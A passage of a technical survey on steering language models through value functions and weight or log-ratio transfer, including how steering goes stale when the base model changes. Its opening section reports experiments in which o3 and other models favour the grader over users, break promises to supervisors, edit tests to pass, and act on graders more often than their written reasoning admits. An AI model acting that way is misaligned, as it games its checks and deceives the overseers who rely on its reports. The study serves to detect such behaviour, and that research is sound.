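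where $R$ is the share of answers with the feature and $\mathrm{logit}\,R = \log(R/(1-R))$. A positive result means that the model follows the grader more than the user. The developer or another authority can take the user's place.

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version being weakly trained, since the original model already favoured the grader.

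The o3 results mentioned earlier come from applying this method to four versions of the model from one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's preference for the grader over each other authority grew during the reinforcement-learning run. Its preferences between the other authorities changed much less.

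Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise after learning what the grader supposedly rewarded. In each case, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
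|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A similar difference appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report. Ordinary honesty tests could miss this dependence if the model believed their graders rewarded honest answers.

Training that rewards cheating had the same kind of effect. Redwood Research had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that learned to pass programming tests by editing the tests. On one feature of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points for the retrained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

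Reading a model's written reasoning is a less reliable way to detect reward-seeking. In targeted tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so a negative result may mean either that a model doesn't seek reward or that it didn't apply what it learned from the documents. The same uncertainty affects the negative result for Olmo 3 described earlier. This kind of test is still needed with guided decoding, because a base model that has learned to please graders keeps that tendency when its decoding is guided.

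### Value estimates inside a policy

A model without a separate value function may still contain something similar. Xu and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to predict from a language model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct. Each input to a probe was a neuron, meaning one coordinate of the model's internal state at a given layer. The probes stayed about as accurate after the least important neurons were removed, leaving less than 1%. Xu and colleagues call the remaining neurons value neurons.

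They also set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning, this reduced accuracy on MATH500 from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of random neurons changed accuracy by less than two points. In one layer, zeroing value neurons also reduced accuracy on school arithmetic from 93.0% to 52.8% but had little effect on recalling facts.

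This doesn't prove that the model uses these neurons to estimate value. They may be important for some other reason, such as having unusually large activations, and Xu and colleagues describe their causal evidence as preliminary. Before the model has written anything, its value neurons predict success only moderately well, but by the end of the answer their AUROC is mostly above 0.8.

Value neurons could let an auditor track a tuned model's chance of success without a second large network or the untuned model. The auditor still needs answers with known rewards to train the probe, and the probe predicts the reward chosen for it, which may not be what the model learned to optimize. The auditor also can't use value neurons as an off switch, because setting them to zero damages the model's ability to reason.

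## What happens when the base model changes?

Developers often replace base models, and a steering component made for one model may not suit the next. A value function can usually still run alongside the new model, but its predictions are based on how the old model finishes answers. A policy update is part of the old model's weights, so the developer has to repeat the training on the new model or find a way to transfer the update. In published tests, both kinds of steering transferred well between closely related models. There is less evidence on distantly related models, and it includes some clear failures.

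### How a value goes stale

The value of a partial answer depends on which model finishes it, so changing the base model can raise or lower that value even when the text and the reward rule stay the same.

Suppose a solution to a mathematics problem can begin with token A, which leads to an algebraic method, or token B, which leads to trial and error. The base model chooses each half the time, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\beta = 0.1$. The old model is poor at algebra. The new one is better at both methods, but its algebra has improved more:

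| | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's success rate | 20% | 50% |
| Old soft value | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| New model's success rate | 90% | 60% |
| New soft value | 0.99 | 0.95 |

If guidance acts only on the first token, the old soft values make B 2.5 times as likely as A, so the model chooses A 29% of the time and B 71% of the time. This guidance raised the old model's success rate from 35% to 41%, but it lowers the new model's from 75% to 69%. With correct values, the new model would choose A 60% of the time and succeed 78% of the time.

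Controlled decoding, which uses expected values, reacts more strongly to the same numbers. This stronger guidance increases both the benefit of correct values and the harm from stale ones. The old expected values of 0.2 and 0.5 make B about 20 times as likely as A, and the new model's success rate falls to 61%. Correct expected values would raise it to 89%.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates staleness from ordinary prediction error. In the notation used here, the error of a value network $V_\theta$ on the new model is

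$$V_\theta(s) - V^{\text{new}}(s) = \big[V_\theta(s) - V^{\text{old}}(s)\big] + \big[V^{\text{old}}(s) - V^{\text{new}}(s)\big]$$

The first bracket is the network's error on the model it was trained for. The second is the difference between the two models. In the example, for expected values, the first bracket is zero and the second is −0.7 after token A. More training on the old model's answers can reduce only the first. The paper also compared the scores of a process reward model, which rates the steps of a solution, with the success rate of a weak model that finished the solutions. The scores were too high, especially on a set of visual mathematics problems unlike the training data.

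### When staleness is harmless

Guidance depends on the differences between the candidates' values. If every value changes by the same amount $c$, every weight is multiplied by the same factor $e^{c/\beta}$, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. A value network can therefore be badly wrong about the new model's success rate and still steer the model correctly.

Whether two changes count as equal depends on the kind of value. For expected values, the success rates have to rise by the same number of percentage points, for example from 20% to 40% after A and from 50% to 70% after B. For soft values with a small $\beta$ and a pass-or-fail reward, they have to grow by the same factor, for example from 20% to 36% and from 50% to 90%.

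A procedure that keeps only the highest-scoring candidate makes the same choice as long as that candidate still ranks first, however much the values change. Block selection and beam search should therefore be less sensitive to stale values than token reweighting.

Staleness also shrinks as the answer nears its end. A finished answer's value is its reward, whichever model wrote it, so the two models' values must agree there. They can differ most at the start, when most of the answer is still unwritten. Staleness depends on the reward too. Whether a half-finished proof succeeds depends heavily on the skill of the model that continues it, but an answer that opens with a refusal will probably stay short and harmless with either model.

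### Moving a value function to another model

A company may change its base model often and would prefer not to retrain the value function each time, so Mudgal and colleagues tested whether a value function trained for one model could guide another. They trained a value function for PaLM 2-XXS and used it, without retraining, to guide two larger models from the same family. The reward was answer length on PaLM 2-S, and helpfulness and harmlessness on PaLM 2-XS. In both cases guidance did about as well as best-of-K, the strongest alternative they tested.

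Best-of-K scores finished answers directly, so changing the base model can't make its scores out of date, and the transferred value function did well to match it. But the researchers didn't train a new value function for either larger model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the transfer reduced performance. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the value function had fallen short of best-of-K even on the model it was trained for. It did better against best-of-K on a different model, which suggests that this comparison is too rough to detect a small loss.

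They also applied the value function, without retraining it, to a version of PaLM 2-XXS tuned with DPO. This combination, described earlier, reached the same quality with fewer candidates. The DPO model was fairly close to the original, about 2.5 nats away. With four candidates, block selection with the old value function did about as well as best-of-4 on the same DPO model.

Iterative Value Refinement has also been tested across model sizes. Liu and colleagues trained a value function on answers from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and used it to guide beam search on three models. The guided search raised the average reward by 11.8 points on the 3-billion-parameter model, 11.5 on a 1-billion-parameter model and 12.8 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The guided 1-billion-parameter model scored higher than the unguided 3-billion-parameter one, at 3.8 compared with 1.6. Again, the 1-billion-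 and 8-billion-parameter models had no value functions of their own for comparison.

A second experiment by the same team did include that comparison, using the standard Llama 3 8B chat model and an "uncensored" version that refuses fewer requests. The researchers trained a value function for each model, then tested each value function with both models on 200 harmful prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The table shows the share of answers that an automated classifier rated safe.

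| Model | No guidance | Standard model's value function | Uncensored model's value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9% | 96.1% | 97.5% |
| Uncensored | 65.3% | 81.0% | 86.2% |

The uncensored model's value function worked better for both models. If staleness were the main problem, the standard model would have done better with its own. The difference was fewer than three prompts on the standard model and about ten on the uncensored one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the uncensored model's answers taught the value function more because they were more varied. This fits the unguided results, in which about 35% of the uncensored model's answers were unsafe, compared with 7% of the standard model's. A value function needs examples of both safe and unsafe answers, and here that seems to have mattered more than matching the model.

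A value network can be much smaller than the model it guides without being transferred from another model. Zhou and colleagues guided a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a 1-billion-parameter network, which they trained on the large model's own answers, so its value estimates fit that model.

Tests across model families come mostly from work on process reward models. *PRM-BAS* (2025) trained one on solutions to visual reasoning problems generated by two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. It then used the reward model's scores to guide beam search on four models that had supplied no training data, including two from the InternVL2 family. The gains carried over to these models, one of which improved by an average of 7.5 points.

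The same paper also measured how much a mismatch hurts performance, keeping Qwen2-VL-7B as the guided model and changing only the source of the training data. A process reward model trained on Qwen2-VL's own solutions did significantly better than one trained on solutions by Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family. Adding the Qwen2.5-VL data to Qwen2-VL's own helped little. A transferred scorer can therefore be much better than no guidance and still clearly worse than one trained for the model in use. Most of the other experiments compared transferred scorers only with no guidance.

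Gains can also fade as a model improves. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) used predicted values to choose among several responses by an agent, a model that acts in an environment over many steps. This substantially raised the success rate of the first two versions of the agent but had little effect on the next two. Stale values may partly explain this, but the later versions probably also had less room to improve.

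### Different vocabularies

A new model may divide text into different tokens, and the effect depends on the form of the steering component.

A single-prefix value network takes text as input, so a developer can convert the new model's output to the network's vocabulary. At each step, the software turns the answer so far and a candidate token back into characters, divides them into tokens from the value network's vocabulary, and has the network score the result. This is somewhat inefficient, because adding a few characters can change how the preceding ones divide into tokens, and the network then has to process those again. The conversion can also produce fragments that were rare in the network's training data. For example, if the new model writes "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", but the value network's vocabulary has a single token for the whole word, the network has to score an answer that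 ends in "un" after the first step.

Scoring longer pieces of text avoids most of this problem, since the software can wait until the end of a word or sentence to score it. Process reward models score whole reasoning steps, which probably helps explain why they can work across model families.

A whole-vocabulary network is harder to move to a new base model. It outputs one value for each token in the old vocabulary, so some of the new model's tokens have no entry and others may be matched to an entry trained for different text. The developer would have to replace and retrain at least the final layer.

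Log-ratio steering has the same difficulty because it multiplies the models' probabilities token by token, so all the models have to assign a probability to the same token. The byte-level method mentioned earlier avoids this by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for single bytes, because the set of possible bytes is the same for every model. Without such a conversion, a developer has to find a pair of tuned and untuned models that uses the new model's vocabulary.

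### Giving the value function a track record

A value network normally stores what it has learned about a language model in its own weights, so it has to be retrained when the model changes. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a value model, also called V0, that receives this information as input instead. V0 takes a new prompt and 256 earlier prompts, each marked with whether the language model answered it correctly, and predicts the chance that the model will answer the new prompt correctly. When the language model changes, the developer supplies the new model's results on earlier prompts and leaves V0's weights unchanged.

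V0 has three parts. An embedding model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small adapter, the only part the researchers trained, condenses each list into features that relate to difficulty. TabPFN, an existing network for making predictions from small tables, then compares the new prompt's features with those in the track record and produces a probability in one pass.

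The obvious way to train it has a flaw. Strong models answer most prompts correctly and weak ones don't, so V0 could reduce its error by judging the model from its record and ignoring the new prompt. To prevent this, the researchers added a loss that compares two prompts under the same record $C$, one that the model answered correctly ($x_w$) and one that it didn't ($x_l$):

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x_w, C) - s(x_l, C)\big)$$

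where $s$ is V0's score before conversion to a probability. Anything that depends only on the record adds the same amount to both scores and cancels, so V0 can lower this loss only by learning which prompts are harder for that model. A second loss keeps the probabilities accurate.

The researchers tested V0 on three models as each went through GRPO training. In one test, V0 predicted which of two checkpoints of the same model was more likely to succeed on the same prompt, and it was right 88% to 96% of the time. A conventional value model updated at every step was right only 55% to 68% of the time, and one retrained from scratch at every step was right 79% to 88% of the time. V0 also remained accurate when trained on one model and applied to another.

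Some of this accuracy came from prompts that had also appeared in V0's training. On new prompts, V0's AUROC for telling a model's successes from its failures fell from about 0.9 to about 0.7. The conventional value model scored 0.51 to 0.56, little better than chance.

V0 works only on prompts, before the model has written anything, so it can't guide the choice of words. In the example with tokens A and B, a new track record could show that the model's success rate had risen from 35% to 75%, but not that A had become the better start. Zhang and colleagues use V0 to decide how many attempts to give each prompt during training and which of several models should answer a user's question. They leave values for individual tokens to future work. GenAC, the generative critic described earlier, scores unfinished solutions, but its developers trained it alongside the model it scored.

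A follow-up checks V0's predictions against fresh results. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, note that V0 can be wrong about unfamiliar or very difficult prompts. Their method scores a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as −1, draws $k$ answers with average reward $\bar{r}$, and blends this average with V0's prediction $V$:

$$b = w\,\bar{r} + (1-w)\,V, \qquad w = \frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2 + 1/k}, \qquad \Delta^2 = \max\left(0,\; (\bar{r} - V)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

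The term $1/k$ is the largest variance that the average of $k$ answers can have. Suppose V0 predicts 0.6, which corresponds to an 80% success rate, and the model writes four answers. If three are correct, the average is 0.5, close enough to 0.6 that chance could easily explain the difference, so $w$ is zero and the method keeps V0's prediction. If all four are wrong, $w$ is 0.90 and the blended estimate is −0.84, which corresponds to a success rate of 8%. When V0's prediction and the answers conflict, the software can also draw more answers before settling on an estimate.

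V0.5 uses the blended estimate as the baseline in policy-gradient training, and it outperformed GRPO on six mathematics tests. The estimate needs complete answers to the prompt, so it has the same limitation as V0.

### Moving a weight change

A developer who has tuned the old model's weights can tune the new model in the same way. The new model generates its own training answers, so they aren't stale, but the developer has to repeat the whole training process.

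The cheapest alternative is to copy the change in the weights. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, subtract the old base model's weights from those of its tuned version and add the difference to the new base model:

$$\theta_{\text{new, tuned}} \approx \theta_{\text{new}} + \left(\theta_{\text{old, tuned}} - \theta_{\text{old}}\right)$$

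This takes no training, but both models need weight matrices of the same shape. It therefore couldn't have been used in the PaLM 2 experiments, where the new models were larger.

Lin and colleagues tested it on the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.0 and 3.1. The change came from all of Meta's tuning, including supervised training. The table gives percentage scores for mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and following instructions (IFEval).

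| Model | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, untuned | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 with 3.0's change | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1, Meta's tuning | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.0, Meta's tuning | 81.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 76.6 |

The transferred change turned an untuned model into one that follows instructions, and on two tests it beat Meta's own tuned version. But on every test except IFEval, the resulting model scored within 1.3 points of the old tuned model, so the developer would mostly have recreated the model they already had. The untuned versions of 3.0 and 3.1 have similar scores, so the new base may have had little to add. Transferring the change in the other direction, from 3.1 to 3.0, raised the MATH score from 17.3% to 44.7%, which suggests that much of the improvement in Llama 3.1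 came from better tuning.

Weight changes from tuning an old model can also fail to improve a newer one. Lin and colleagues tuned Llama 3.0's chat model on Turkish, Malagasy and Sinhala, then added each language's weight changes to the 3.1 chat model. On a multilingual knowledge test, the new model's score rose from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy. It fell from 33.0% to 32.3% in Sinhala, where the new model was already better than the tuned old one.

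Transfer fails badly when the two models are too far apart. Lin and colleagues showed this with five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, an open model. Pretraining had a long first stage on general web text and a short second stage on higher-quality and more technical text. They tuned each checkpoint on the same mathematics examples and added the resulting changes to the final checkpoint:

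| Source of the change | Final checkpoint's GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| No change added | 65.5% |
| First stage, 300,000 steps | 19.6% |
| First stage, 600,000 steps | 17.3% |
| End of the first stage | 70.3% |
| Middle of the second stage | 77.1% |
| Tuned directly | 75.5% |

The change from a nearby checkpoint worked slightly better than direct tuning, while changes from distant checkpoints destroyed most of the model's ability. Lin and colleagues attribute this to linear connectivity. Two models are linearly connected if every model on the straight line between their weights also performs well. A change learned on one is then likely to work on the other.

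The target model also has to be capable enough to benefit from the transfer. Adding the final checkpoint's change to the earliest checkpoint lowered the earlier model's score from 13.2% to 11.9%, although direct tuning would have raised it to 45.1%. These experiments used supervised tuning. Lin and colleagues also report successfully transferring changes from DPO and GRPO, but between closely related released models.

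Even an imperfect transfer can save work. Lin and colleagues found that adding the changes from tuning the old model to the new model, then tuning further, often led to faster learning and higher accuracy. For a series of releases, they suggest carrying the changes forward each time and then tuning a little more.

### Training on another model's log-ratios

When the new model has a different size, its developer can transfer the change in token probabilities instead of the change in weights. Proxy tuning does this during decoding, which requires running two extra models for every answer. *Proxy OPD* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains the new model to include the change, so it can generate answers without the extra models.

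Their method is a form of on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained writes answers and a teacher model supplies a target for each token. The usual target is the teacher's own probabilities. This mixes two things, as the log-ratio between the teacher and the new model shows:

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi_{\text{new}}} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}} + \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{new}}}$$

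Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the teacher before reinforcement learning and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the new base model. The first term is what the teacher learned from the reward, and the second is how the two base models already differed. If reinforcement learning had changed nothing, ordinary distillation would still make the new model imitate the old base model.

Proxy OPD keeps only the first term and adds a KL penalty for moving away from the new base model. For a given prefix, the best policy is the one log-ratio steering with strength $\alpha$ would produce. Fu and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and about 0.67 with a 1.7-billion-parameter one.

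The table shows average percentage scores on four sets of competition mathematics problems. The new model in each case was Qwen3-8B, which scored 17.3% before training and 44.5% after 400 steps of its own reinforcement learning.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Ordinary distillation | Proxy OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, tuned | 25.5 | 28.3 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, tuned | 46.5 | 43.6 | 47.5 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 45.2 | 44.1 | 52.5 |

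With Proxy OPD, the new model did better than each of its teachers. The third row is a transfer between generations, since another team had made the Skywork model from Qwen2.5-7B. This transfer gave a better result than reinforcement learning on the new model itself, but Skywork's developers had used several datasets and training methods, so the two results didn't come from equal amounts of training. Ordinary distillation did better than Proxy OPD in one case, instruction following with the smallest teacher, by 47.7% to 45.1%.

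Log-ratios can also become outdated. By the log-ratio identity, they represent each token's advantage when the teacher's family of models finishes the answer. Fu and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing the 1.7-billion-parameter model's log-ratios with those from Qwen3-8B's own reinforcement learning. Across 2,048 answers, the median correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.47 for the signal in ordinary distillation. The correlation between token rankings was only 0.32. The two models' log-ratios seem to match for the tokens that changed most, but much less for the rest.

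Repeated transfers lose some of the benefit. When Fu and colleagues transferred the 4-billion-parameter model's change to the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from there to Qwen3-8B, the final score was 43.9%, compared with 47.5% for direct transfer. All their experiments used Qwen models with a common vocabulary.

### Costs and warning signs

Copying a weight change takes almost no compute, so a developer can try it first. Proxy OPD is worthwhile if a suitable teacher already exists or will serve several models. On eight A100 processors, transferring the change to Qwen3-8B took about 25 hours, compared with 165 hours for reinforcement learning. But training the 4-billion-parameter teacher for 500 steps took 193 hours, because each step was only slightly faster than with the larger model. With this teacher, Proxy OPD takes less total time than reinforcement learning if the developer updates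 at least two models. Matching the quality of direct training took a 1,200-step teacher and 459 hours, which raises the minimum to four models.

Reusing a value network trained for the old base model requires no new training, and replacing it takes less computation than updating the policy. In the rough units used earlier, retraining a 1-billion-parameter value network for a new 8-billion-parameter model takes about 11 units per token (8 to write the text and 3 to train the network), compared with 32 for policy training. Over many answers, the computation for guidance can exceed this saving.

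The training method determines how much old data a developer can reuse. CD-FUDGE and Q♯ require new answers from the new base model. With CD-Q, a developer could keep the old answers and their rewards and recalculate only the next-token probabilities, provided the vocabulary is the same.

Stale guidance can be hard to notice. The new model still supplies the base probabilities, so the text remains fluent, and the value network's scores look normal. The simplest check is to compare answers with guidance on and off, as described earlier. In the example with tokens A and B, where stale values lower the success rate from 75% to 69%, the developer would need about 400 answers with guidance and 400 without for the difference to reach two standard errors.

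This check can detect only guidance that has become harmful. To find out whether outdated values still help, but less than new ones would, the developer needs to run the earlier test with fresh completions on several candidate tokens and see whether the network still ranks them correctly.

Rising reward-model scores can also be misleading. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, a policy trained against a fixed process reward model kept earning higher predicted rewards on validation tasks after its actual success rate had peaked and begun to fall. The policy had moved too far from the reward model's training text. The researchers also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, but all their scores kept rising, so disagreement between them would not have revealed the problem. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends testing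 a reward model with the search method, language models and model families it will be used with, because accuracy on a fixed dataset may not carry over.

Any mathematics test would have exposed the failed weight transfer in the OLMo 2 case, but smaller losses are easy to miss if the developer tests only the skill the change was meant to add. For example, Llama 3.1 with the transferred change was better than Meta's version at following instructions but 20 points worse on MATH. The Llama experiment did not test refusals or other safety behaviour, so a developer who transfers a safety-trained change would have to repeat the safety tests on the new model.
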